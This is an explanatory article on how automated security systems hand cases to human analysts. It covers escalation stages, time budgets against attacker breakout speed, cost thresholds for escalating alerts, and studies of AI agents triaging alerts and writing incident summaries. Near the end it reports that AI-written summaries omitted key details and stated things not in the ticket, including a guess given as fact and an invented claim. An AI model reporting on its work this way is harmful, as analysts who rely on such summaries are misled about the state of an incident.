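# Human escalation paths for automated security systems

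## Automated security systems and the points where people take over

Automated security systems are programs that monitor an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack. They sort most of the activity they record without human help, and some also respond to it, for instance by cutting a laptop off from the network. A small share of cases goes to people, either because the evidence is ambiguous or because the next step could disrupt the organisation's own work. The escalation path is the whole route from the system's decision to involve a person to that person's completed action. Besides software, it includes a paging service, a duty rota, a set of permissions and the person on call, who may be asleep when the alert arrives.

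That person usually works in or for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A large bank may run its own SOC around the clock. A smaller firm may have two people working office hours, or may pay an outside company to monitor its systems. SOC staff work from alerts, which are machine-generated notices that something may be an attack. Many alerts have harmless explanations, such as an employee logging in while on holiday. When people judge that an event is a real attack or security failure and start responding to it, they call it an incident.

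### The tools and the analysts

The basic tool of a SOC is security information and event management (SIEM) software, which collects logs from servers, firewalls and login services in one place and correlates them. Correlation helps because single events often look innocent. People often log in from unfamiliar countries, and they also create rules that file incoming mail in folders they never open. If both happen on one account within ten minutes, an analyst should suspect that a thief is using the account and hiding replies from its owner.

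Endpoint detection and response (EDR) uses a small program on each laptop and server to record which other programs start, what they change and where they connect. It can also act on command, for example by stopping a program or isolating the computer. Some network appliances cannot run EDR. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm, describes spies who kept long-term access to networks by hiding on such appliances.

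Scripted response tools join these systems together. An engineer writes a playbook in advance (look up the address, check the device, open a ticket, disable the account), and the software runs the same steps for every alert of that type. Nobody fixes an AI agent's steps in advance. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model plans, calls on tools, observes the results and adapts what it does next. Given an odd login, an agent might query the log store, compare the device with the ones the employee normally uses, search old tickets for a similar case and write up a verdict on whether the alert is malicious or benign.

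Security alerts can go through a great deal of filtering before they reach a person. According to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*, the threat-hunting team at the security company CrowdStrike identifies more than 14 million leads a day for further analysis, which result in about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. No staff could read that many leads by hand, so the choice is at which stage of the filtering to involve people.

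Security operations centers traditionally divide alert handling into tiers. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, deciding whether to close or escalate each one. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts and work out how far an attacker has got. Tier 3 analysts take the hardest cases, hunt for intruders that no alert has caught and write new detection rules. A manager or incident lead usually holds the authority for disruptive steps, such as shutting down a payment server. In a small team, one person may do all of this. Where an AI agent takes over tier 1 work, the first person on a case is a tier 2 analyst who has not watched it develop.

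### Approval, supervision and audit

Suppose the software concludes that an attacker controls a clerk's laptop and that isolating it would stop the attack. An organisation can involve a person in that step in three different ways.

Under approval, which practitioners call having a human "in the loop", the laptop stays connected until a person agrees to isolate it. Under supervision, or "on the loop", the software isolates the laptop at once and tells a person, who can reconnect it. Under audit, the software isolates the laptop and a person reviews the case later, perhaps in a weekly sample of closed alerts. An auditor can correct the rule that caused a mistake, but too late to help the clerk.

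The choice of arrangement determines who is harmed when a person responds slowly. A forty-minute delay by an approver gives the attacker forty more minutes. The same delay by a supervisor gives the attacker no extra time, but a clerk whose healthy laptop was cut off loses forty minutes of work, and on a hospital ward or a factory line that could be the worse outcome. Supervision also works only if the action can be reversed in practice. Reconnecting a laptop is easy, but restoring a server that crashed when the software cut it off may take a day. An organisation can therefore sensibly use all three arrangements at once, with audit for blocking a known malicious web address, supervision for isolating laptops and approval for anything that touches the main servers.

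Shahriar and colleagues sort security agents on a similar scale. Level 0 systems only recommend, and level 1 copilots assist a human operator. Level 2 agents run parts of a workflow alone but need approval at critical points, while level 3 agents run the whole workflow with little or no human intervention. Level 3 covers both supervision and audit, which is a gap for planning escalation paths because only a supervisor needs a pager. Shahriar and colleagues also observe that the levels describe the authority designers give a system, and that the same language model can be used in a level 1 copilot and a level 3 agent.

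Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that agents built for attack are more autonomous than agents built for defence, which often need human approval. Those papers show how researchers design agents, and working SOCs may configure theirs differently. If the pattern holds in practice, the defending side has to wait for a person, and the length of that wait matters a great deal.

### The stages of the path

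A case that needs a person passes through eight stages.

1. Detect: software records activity that matches a rule or departs from the normal pattern, and raises an alert.
2. Triage: software or a tier 1 analyst decides whether to close the alert or escalate it.
3. Notify: the system pages the person on duty, by phone call, app or text message.
4. Acknowledge: that person confirms that they have received the page and taken the case. This is the handoff, the moment when responsibility passes from the system to a person. A page that nobody has answered has not moved the responsibility anywhere.
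5. Understand: the person reads the evidence and forms a view of what is happening and how far it has gone.
6. Decide: the person chooses a response, or gets permission from somebody who may choose it.
7. Act: the person or the software carries out containment, an action that limits the attack, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account.
8. Confirm: somebody checks that the action worked and that the attacker has no other way in.

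Accounts of security work often leave out the middle of this list. For example, Shahriar and colleagues take their defensive stages from the incident-handling guide of NIST, the US standards agency. The stages run from detection to triage to remediation and response. This is a fair description of the technical work, but it has no separate stage for finding a person, waiting for an answer and letting that person catch up.

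The last steps on the list are also easy to neglect. A case study in *Nowhere, man* (2026), the yearly report of Sophos, a security company that monitors customers and investigates breaches, describes an attacker who stole employees' passwords and login sessions through fake sign-in pages. People at the organisation knew about the attack for days without finishing their response or checking the result. They were slow to reset the credentials, so the attacker kept a working session. Nearly a week later, a third wave of phishing emails went out from another employee's genuine address, and employees fell for it again. The attacker replayed a stolen session that was still valid, so the system never asked for a second login factor. Sophos' responders stopped the attack before it did much damage, but by then it had affected more than a fifth of the staff.

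### The time budget

An escalation path works only if it finishes before the attacker does. Written out, the condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{triage}} + t_{\text{notify}} + t_{\text{acknowledge}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{confirm}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time the attacker needs to do serious harm, and both sides start from the attacker's first step. Confirmation belongs in the sum because an isolation command that failed has stopped nothing, and whoever discovers the failure must then act again with less time left.

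In this invented example, an attacker needs 30 minutes to get from one laptop to the file servers. To keep the arithmetic simple, detection is instant and containment works the first time, so confirmation adds no time. The attack happens at night, and the first person on call sleeps through the page.

| Step | Minutes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 3 | 3 |
| First page, no answer | 5 | 8 |
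| Second page, answered by the backup | 5 | 13 |
| Understanding the case | 15 | 28 |
| Waiting for approval | 5 | 33 |
| Isolating the laptop | 2 | 35 |

The escalation path takes 35 minutes, but the attacker reaches the servers at minute 30. At that point, an analyst who already understands the case is waiting for a manager to approve the isolation.

No step in the table is unreasonable on its own, and the result depends on one missed page. If the first person had answered after $x$ minutes, the total would have been $25 + x$ minutes, which is under 30 for any answer within the five minutes. This path would therefore pass a daytime test even though it fails on the night in question.

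Some steps are easier to shorten than others. Paging both people at once removes the first five-minute wait and brings the total to 30 minutes, which is still not enough. Letting the analyst isolate a laptop without asking anyone saves the same amount, and doing both brings the total to 25. The longest step is the 15 minutes the analyst spends understanding the case. If the page arrived with the evidence already assembled and the analyst needed only 8 minutes, that change alone would bring the total to 28. The risk is that the analyst may be faster only because they are agreeing with the machine. Triage and isolation together take five minutes, so shortening them would save little.

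Letting the software isolate laptops by itself, under supervision, saves the most time. Containment then happens at minute 5, after only triage and action. Paging someone, reading the case and deciding still take half an hour, but the attacker is shut out in the meantime. The drawback is that every false alarm (harmless activity judged malicious) leaves somebody without a usable laptop until a person has worked through the case.

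The example assumes instant detection, which is rare in practice. If the first alert comes after ten minutes, the defenders have only twenty of the attacker's thirty minutes left to respond. Planning with averages is also risky. An escalation path that takes 25 minutes on average will still be too slow against attackers who take 30 on average when a slow response coincides with a fast attack.

### How fast attackers move

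The thirty-minute figure is invented but plausible. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's initial access and the first move onto another system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike describes as a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

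Breakout marks the point at which defenders have more than one machine to clean, so it is a reasonable deadline for isolating a single laptop but a poor estimate of when data theft begins. Theft sometimes comes first. In one intrusion described by CrowdStrike (2026), the attacker began taking data within four minutes of getting in. No escalation path that requires human approval can reliably act within four minutes, let alone 27 seconds, so containment can happen in time against the quickest attackers only if somebody has authorised it beforehand.

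Sophos measures a different interval, from the attacker's first access to the first attempt on Active Directory, the Microsoft service that holds the accounts and permissions of a Windows network. An intruder who controls it can usually reach any part of the network. The median interval was 3.40 hours, counting both failed and successful attempts, and Sophos reports that attackers reached this point 70 per cent faster than a year earlier. Where attackers stole data, they did so about 79 hours after the attack began. A 35-minute escalation path is well within either interval if something raises an alert near the start.

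Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the earliest sign of any attacker and the earliest activity of the second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That activity includes malware arriving automatically, so the 22 seconds does not measure how quickly people in the second group act. The first group once advertised the access on a criminal forum and waited for a buyer. In many cases it now installs the second group's software during the original infection, which gives the second group a way in before any of its members need to act. These handoffs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

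The more useful moment for an escalation path is when a human attacker starts exploring the network or moving between machines. Mandiant reports that in one 2025 case, an employee's browser picked up a malicious download from a compromised website. About 70 minutes later, one group of attackers installed a tool belonging to a second group, which began working by hand about 45 minutes after that. The defenders therefore had nearly two hours when only one computer was infected. The attackers later stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware.

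In another of Mandiant's cases, the defenders had a similar amount of time and succeeded. A company still recovering from a ransomware attack was infected again by the same route. The intruders moved between machines and created new accounts, but the security team removed them within two hours of their arrival. Mandiant attributes the speed to the team's heightened vigilance after the first attack, which few teams can sustain. It also notes that the team responded only to the second group's behaviour, when removing the original download would have confined the problem to one system. The 22 seconds matter for triage because an alert for ordinary, low-grade malware may be the only warning before a serious intrusion. A SOC that leaves such alerts until morning has used up its time to respond before anyone is paged.

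Dwell time, the number most often quoted about breaches, does not belong in the escalation time budget, because it counts the days from an attacker's arrival to detection, and most of the escalation path comes after detection. The median in 2025 was 3 days in Sophos' cases and 14 in Mandiant's. SANS, a security training institute, cautions that such statistics reflect each organisation's own view, and these two companies see very different cases. Of Sophos' 661 cases, 69 per cent came from customers whose systems it was already monitoring, and 84 per cent came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Monitoring shortens dwell time; the median was 2 days for the monitored customers and 5 for the organisations that called in Sophos' incident responders. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks and sees more spies, as well as North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false identities.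 Both groups try to stay hidden for as long as they can, and the median for each was 122 days.

A short dwell time can also mean that the attacker finished quickly, rather than that defenders caught the intrusion early. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, through a ransom demand or the encryption itself.

These firms disagree about whether AI is behind the acceleration. CrowdStrike says AI has shortened breakout times. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and Sophos' responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in their caseload, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. Sophos adds that attackers' use of AI to write messages is nearly impossible to prove, so its count is a minimum. It also calls automation and orchestration, the linking of attack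 steps without a person in between, the obvious next use. Mandiant's and Sophos' judgements rest on cases from 2025 or earlier, so they offer little reassurance that a time budget is short enough now. The 29-minute breakout time is also last year's average, so an escalation path sized to it may be too slow for faster or more recent attacks.

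## Deciding which alerts reach a person

Wrongly escalating an alert at the triage stage wastes some of a person's time, but wrongly closing one is harder to recover from, because the alert may never get a second look and none of the later stages begin.

### The cost rule

Suppose an alert has probability $p$ of belonging to a real attack, a review costs $c$ and a missed attack costs $M$. Escalating costs $c$ whatever the alert turns out to be. Closing costs nothing if the alert is harmless and $M$ if it is real, which averages out at $pM$. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

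$$p > \frac{c}{M}$$

Suppose a review takes an analyst 15 minutes and costs 25 dollars, and a missed attack costs 250,000 dollars. The threshold is then 1 in 10,000, so an analyst who is 99.9 per cent sure that an alert is harmless should still escalate it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use $c/(c+M)$ instead, because they count a review as a cost only when the alert was harmless. With these figures, their formula gives 1 in 10,001, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

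*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications from 2018 to 2022. About one in 10,000 was linked to a successful attack. With the costs above, an average alert at that SOC is right at the threshold for review, so any alert slightly more suspicious than average justifies one.

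$M$ is difficult to estimate because the loss from closing a real alert depends on how many others the same attack sets off. The 0.01 per cent is a share of alerts, and the SOC had only 11 successful attacks in the period. In one of them, an intruder took over a database server and used it to attack other machines, which set off more than 1,000 alerts. An analyst who closed one of those would have lost very little. If an intruder sets off only one alert, closing it could cost the full 250,000 dollars. Severity labels don't reliably distinguish these cases, since in Mandiant's investigations an alert for ordinary malware was sometimes the only early warning of a serious intrusion. Four of the 11 attacks set off no network alerts, so no threshold on those alerts would have caught them.

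The rule also requires $p$ to be calibrated, meaning that among alerts scored at 1 per cent, about one in a hundred is an attack. Many detection tools produce uncalibrated scores, which Chowdhury and Tanvir correct before applying the threshold. A score of 1 in 10,000 is much harder to check than one of 50 per cent, because 10,000 such alerts should contain only about one attack, and finding none is weak evidence that the score is wrong.

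Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts even if they fall below the threshold for escalation. They define an uncertain alert as one with a 45 to 55 per cent probability of being an attack. But they also assume that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 9 per cent, so the rule only covers alerts that would be escalated anyway. The mistake is easy to make because an alert with even odds of being an attack feels doubtful, but the decision to escalate is only doubtful for alerts near the threshold.

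### Why capacity sets the threshold in practice

The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. Reviewing even 24,000 alerts a day would cost $600,000 at $25 each and take 6,000 hours at 15 minutes each. The team would run out of time to review alerts long before it reached the limit set by the cost rule.

The simulation in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that 400 alerts arrive each hour. An analyst spends 48 minutes of the hour on them, taking from one minute for a harmless alert to four and a half for a critical one. At that rate, the analyst can read between 11 and 48 of the 400, even with no breaks in cover.

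In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) describe software that ranks alerts by risk. Analysts work down the list until they run out of time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, common in fraud detection, in which a model passes only a fraction of cases to human reviewers because their capacity is limited.

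Ranking can work well with simple signals. Uetz and colleagues scored each alert on the severity of its detection rule, how many alerts and how many different kinds of alert the same machine had produced around that time, how rare the alert type was, and how irregularly it occurred. The number of different kinds was the most useful signal, since a misconfigured program tends to set off one rule many times while an intruder sets off several. Across eight data sets, a randomly chosen true alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92 per cent of the time on average, against 72 per cent when alerts were ranked by severity alone. In one set with 44 true alerts among 9,186, the top tenth of the list held 43 of them, compared with about 29 under severity ranking. Seven of the data sets came from test networks with simulated users, but the method did just as well on the eighth, which came from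 a real network.

However, the best version uses alerts from before and after the one it is scoring to judge what else was happening on the machine, so the score arrives up to half an hour late. That delay is about as long as CrowdStrike's average breakout time. When Uetz and colleagues restricted the software to earlier alerts, the 92 per cent fell to 75. The better ranking therefore suits a queue that analysts work through during the day, but it is too slow for deciding whom to wake at night.

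A threshold set by capacity also changes with the staff rota. An alert that somebody would read at noon may go unread at 3 a.m., though the risk is the same. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) counts alerts that nobody decided on separately from false alarms, as an "uninvestigated rate". SOCs would do well to copy this, because an alert that nobody had time for is easy to record as harmless. They can then use the cost rule to price the backlog. If an unread alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real attack, leaving it unread costs 250 dollars on average, ten times the cost of reading it.

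### The base-rate problem

A more accurate detector helps less than one would expect. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why in 2000. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real attack. Its detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless alerts. On an average day the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
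|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Harmless | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |

About one in 101 flagged alerts is a real attack, or roughly 1 per cent. Most people guess about 99 per cent because they confuse this figure with the chance that the detector flags an attack. Ignoring how rare attacks are in this way is called the base-rate fallacy.

Catching every attack would barely change the chance that a flagged alert is real. Cutting false alarms from 1 per cent of harmless alerts to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 9 per cent, which is why Axelsson treats the false alarm rate as the limiting factor.

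A queue in which 1 per cent of alerts are real passes the cost rule, because that share is a hundred times the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Reading all 101 alerts costs about 2,500 dollars. Each cleared alert has about a one in a million chance of being real and can safely be left unread. The problem is how people behave when nearly every alert they read is harmless. Axelsson drew on studies of power stations and factories to argue that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Seeing real attacks only rarely may also make people worse at spotting them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an experiment in which one group trained on alarms that were 52 per cent real and another on alarms that were 12 per cent real. When both groups then judged a set that was 32 per cent real, the group trained on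 the higher share caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

One option is to gather more evidence on each alert before deciding whether to send it to a person. Roelofs (2024) combined weak signals from several sources at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and the combined model detected all 592 known attacks with two false alarms. AI agents can gather evidence more flexibly, since they can choose what to look up for each alert.

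### How AI agents miss attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) tests AI agents that investigate security alerts. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded logs through a working SIEM system. An agent starts with only a single alert, decides how to search the logs, and then escalates or closes the alert. The main test used 1,247 alerts from one four-day scenario, 225 of them related to an attack. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

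The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent. Some of the counts below follow by arithmetic from the scores they report.

| Method | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs a few searches and gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
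| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method did best, while Chain-of-Verification did worst despite processing more than six times as much text per alert. The logs usually held enough evidence to justify an escalation, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one of the five methods. Tsegai and colleagues reviewed the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring faults.

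Agents treat empty searches as proof that an alert is harmless. ReAct closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. But a search can return nothing because the time window was too narrow or because the attack left no other trace. The habit is hard to notice in a queue of mostly harmless alerts, because closing the alert is usually correct. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attack alerts.

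Self-review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine retrieved no new evidence and reinterpreted the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in context.

Agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a closed alert may never be examined again. With four of the five methods, agents had found less evidence when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. ReAct agents averaged 0.92 productive searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

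### How AIDA changes the investigation

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It divides the work among three language-model agents and one ordinary program:

1. The Strategist, an AI agent, reads the alert and decides what to look up.
2. The Executor, a program with no language model, runs each search. It records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed, in a ledger whose entries nobody can overwrite.
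3. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
4. The Adversary, a second agent, checks the verdict against the ledger without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
5. The Judge, a third agent, decides. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack. It may close the alert only with positive evidence of a harmless cause, or after an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. Otherwise it names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a limit of three.

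One alert was for a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins from the same address in three minutes and was 95 per cent confident that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting automatically would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1 per cent) and escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts. It now ran more searches before closing an alert (4.8 on average) than before escalating one (2.3).

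The low miss rate seems to come mostly from how the Strategist investigates, and probably not from the debate between the agents. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each missed four, but the Strategist raised five false alarms and the full system raised one. Under the Strategist's instructions, closing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, it should try other searches when the first ones return nothing, and finding nothing does not make an alert harmless. A SOC could copy these instructions and use about a fifth of the full system's processing.

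There are good reasons to distrust the 3.1 per cent. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning websites for hidden pages and weak spots. Two detection rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A simple filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known to build that filter in advance, but attack and harmless alerts in a live queue are unlikely to be so easy to separate. The Strategist's instructions also mention scanning specifically, and the researchers adjusted AIDA's prompts using other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not involve website scanning. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but one of those missed came from an intruder gaining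 administrator rights, a late and dangerous step in an attack.

In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and wrongly flagged two of 317 harmless ones. These results are encouraging, though the recordings come from the same family of test networks.

### From the benchmark to a live queue

AIDA's results imply 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2 per cent. Tsegai and colleagues do not apply this rate to live conditions, but in a queue of 10,000 alerts a day with one real attack, the same error rate would produce roughly 120 false escalations for each real one. Fewer than 1 per cent of escalations would then be real, compared with about 95 per cent in the benchmark.

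With a sample of this size, the number of false escalations could plausibly be from about 70 to 200 a day. The second scenario's false alarm rate would give about 60. At 15 minutes each, 120 reviews a day would take 30 hours, or nearly four full shifts. If three minutes were enough for each review, they would take six hours.

The choice of language model matters as much as the design. With Gemma4 31B, AIDA caught all 54 attack alerts in the smaller test but wrongly escalated about one in eight harmless alerts, which would be more than 1,200 a day in the live queue. With Llama 3.1 8B, it missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts. A SOC that changes the model behind its triage agent should therefore measure the rates of missed attacks and false escalations again.

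### Other reasons to involve a person

Some alerts should go to a person whatever their score, such as those with missing logs. If the relevant server stopped sending logs an hour ago, a search of that hour will find nothing, and an agent that can't tell missing logs from a lack of activity may close the alert. AIDA's ledger separates searches that failed from searches that found nothing, so a rule can stop the software from closing an alert when a source needed for the verdict was unavailable. The triage system in *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) instead labels alerts with insufficient evidence "undetermined" and counts them as non-actionable, along with false alarms. A SOC using a system like this should check whether anyone reads the undetermined alerts.

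The cost rule also accounts for critical assets directly. If a breach of the payment server would cost 2.5 million dollars instead of 250,000, the threshold for its alerts falls to 1 in 100,000. Many SOCs approximate this by raising the risk score of alerts from important machines. Uetz and colleagues describe the practice but left it out of their tests, because the adjustments are subjective and anyone who knows where the attacks are can bias them. There is therefore little evidence on how large the adjustments should be.

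Conflicting evidence is also a reasonable trigger, but using it can slow triage and produce many false escalations. CORTEX runs separate checks on an alert and escalates if any of them finds a problem. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, it cut the reported false-positive rate from 24.9 to 14.2 per cent, but took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. The ALERT-BENCH results show what can happen when the checks are weak. Escalating every alert that any of the five original methods would have escalated would have cut the misses to 11.6 per cent, but it would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At 10,000 alerts a day, that is about 1,400 false escalations.

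Learning to defer tries to learn from experience when to escalate. One model judges the case, and a second decides whether to trust that judgement or pass the case to a person. In the simplest version, four classifiers vote on an alert's priority, and the alert goes to an analyst if fewer than three agree. L2DHF, a system by Jalalvand and colleagues, replaces this fixed rule with a trained model. The system first checks whether an analyst has already judged a matching alert and, if so, reuses that priority. Otherwise, the model either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to an analyst. The model learns from each of the analyst's answers, so over time it should defer the alerts the classifiers get wrong and stop deferring the others.

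In a simulated 12-week run on two public network data sets, L2DHF was 13 to 16 per cent more accurate than the alternatives on critical alerts in one set and 60 to 67 per cent more accurate in the other. In the first set it also sent 37 per cent fewer alerts to the analyst. But the simulated analyst's answers came from the data sets' own labels, so they were always correct. A real analyst gets tired and will sometimes mark an attack as harmless, and L2DHF would then treat every matching alert as harmless without sending it to the analyst.

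### Should closing an alert take more evidence than escalating it?

The argument for a stricter standard for closing alerts is based on the harm a wrongly closed alert can do, and on the chance that it won't get the second look an escalated alert does. But analysts must spend time on every doubtful alert the software leaves open. Comparing AIDA with Direct-Prompt gives a rough idea of this trade-off, although they differ in more than their standard for closing.

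At 10,000 alerts a day, Direct-Prompt would raise about 10 false alarms and AIDA about 117. Reviewing the extra 107 would take 27 hours of analyst time and cost about 2,700 dollars a day. AIDA's chance of catching an attack is 37 percentage points higher, which is worth about 93,000 dollars per attack at the costs used above. The extra reviews are therefore worth their cost if a real attack occurs at least every five weeks or so.

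The centre in Yang and colleagues' study had 11 successful attacks in a little over four years, or about one every 20 weeks. At that rate, the extra reviews are worthwhile only if a missed attack costs about a million dollars or more. Many breaches cost that much, but the reviews are less clearly worthwhile than the usual argument from asymmetric costs implies. The calculation also assumes that analysts stay equally alert with either queue. About 1 in 17 of Direct-Prompt's escalations would be real, against fewer than 1 in 100 of AIDA's. If analysts reading AIDA's longer queue recognised real attacks only 62 per cent as often as those reading Direct-Prompt's, AIDA's advantage would disappear.

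A stricter standard can mean making the software search further before it closes an alert, or sending the alert to a person whenever doubt remains. There is little reason not to make the software search further everywhere, since AIDA takes 13 seconds and costs 11 cents per alert on average. Sending doubtful alerts to a person accounts for the 27 hours, and is easiest to justify for critical systems and for alerts that may be the only trace of an attack.

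The best candidates for automatic closure are alerts with a known, harmless and specific cause. Yang and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the alerts they studied were benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. One example is a warning about an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. A rule that closes this warning should name the machine and the software version, and expire when the old system is retired. It should apply only if the relevant logs were available, and record why the warning was closed so that someone can later check a sample of the closures.

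Closing alerts by type alone is much riskier. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who resort to blanket suppression rules, which create blind spots that attackers can exploit. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) presents a system that learns to automate analysts' triage decisions. If analysts routinely closed a certain kind of alert unread, a system trained on their decisions would probably learn to close it too.

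Besides the benign triggers, at least another 27 per cent of the alerts in Yang and colleagues' data came from failed attacks. Even if software could safely close every alert of both kinds, a team of nine would still have between about 5,800 and 32,000 alerts a day to read.

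## What the person receives and how well they check it

Understanding the case was the longest step in the earlier example of a night-time attack. Good notes from the software can shorten that step, but if the notes are mainly arguments for a conclusion, the person may agree without checking it. The handoff then adds delay without catching any mistakes.

### The handoff record

The handoff record is the message or ticket that a person receives with the case. Here is a poor one, with invented details:

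> HIGH SEVERITY: AI analysis of multiple risk signals indicates that D. Okafor's account is likely compromised (94% confidence). Immediate attention is recommended.

An analyst who receives this at 2.25 a.m. has to log in to several systems and repeat the investigation. A usable record of the same case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | 02:14: sign-in to D. Okafor's account (payroll) from Romania, with the correct password and second factor. 02:19: new inbox rule hides any mail containing "bank details". |
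| Evidence | Links to the sign-in log entry, the inbox rule and the account's last 90 days of sign-ins (all from the UK). |
| Not checked | Okafor's laptop, which has sent no logs since 01:50. Travel bookings, which the software cannot read. Nobody has phoned Okafor. |
| Already done | 02:21: software signed the account out everywhere. The password is unchanged, so an intruder could sign in again. |
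| Decision needed | Disable the account? |
| Deadline | 03:30, when a payroll job on this account sends payments to the bank. |
| Effect and undo | Disabling the account also stops the payroll job. To undo: re-enable the account (2 minutes), then restart the job by hand. |

The "not checked" field is the easiest to leave out, because an AI agent writes its report from whatever its searches returned. Without that field, the analyst may mistake missing logs for evidence that the laptop is clean, much as Tsegai and colleagues' agents misread empty searches.

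A deadline should be a clock time with a reason. An analyst can't rank two urgent cases if both are marked "immediate", but can if the deadlines show that one has an hour to spare. The last field lets the analyst act while still unsure. Disabling the account would waste a few minutes and delay payroll if Okafor is on holiday in Romania, but leaving it open could let the company's wages be stolen if an intruder has it.

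A usable record leaves out the confidence score. The analyst already knows from being paged that the software rated the case as serious, and a score of 94 per cent means little unless somebody has checked that the software's scores are calibrated.

### What AI-written summaries leave out

Language models can draft these records quickly, but a fluent draft may leave out something important. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied AI summaries with 18 of Google's security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, summarised each incident from the notes in its ticket. Analysts read the ticket and compared the AI summary with the one a colleague had written at the time.

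The analysts preferred the human summary in 61 per cent of 211 comparisons. They complained of missing details in the AI summary in 35 per cent and of factual errors in 42 per cent. They complained of missing details most often in malware cases, in 62 per cent of comparisons.

One summary left out what was stored on a compromised machine, which affected how serious the incident was. Another left out that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using an exposed key. Others omitted parts of the response, such as contacting the people who needed to update their machines. These details would matter to someone taking over the case.

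Some of the factual errors would be worse in a handoff. One summary implied that the security software had blocked a piece of malware before it ran, when the first stage had run and only the second had failed. An analyst who believed this might not look for what the malware had already done. Another summary presented a guess about how a key had leaked as fact. A third claimed that a project's owner was working to improve security, which appeared nowhere in the ticket.

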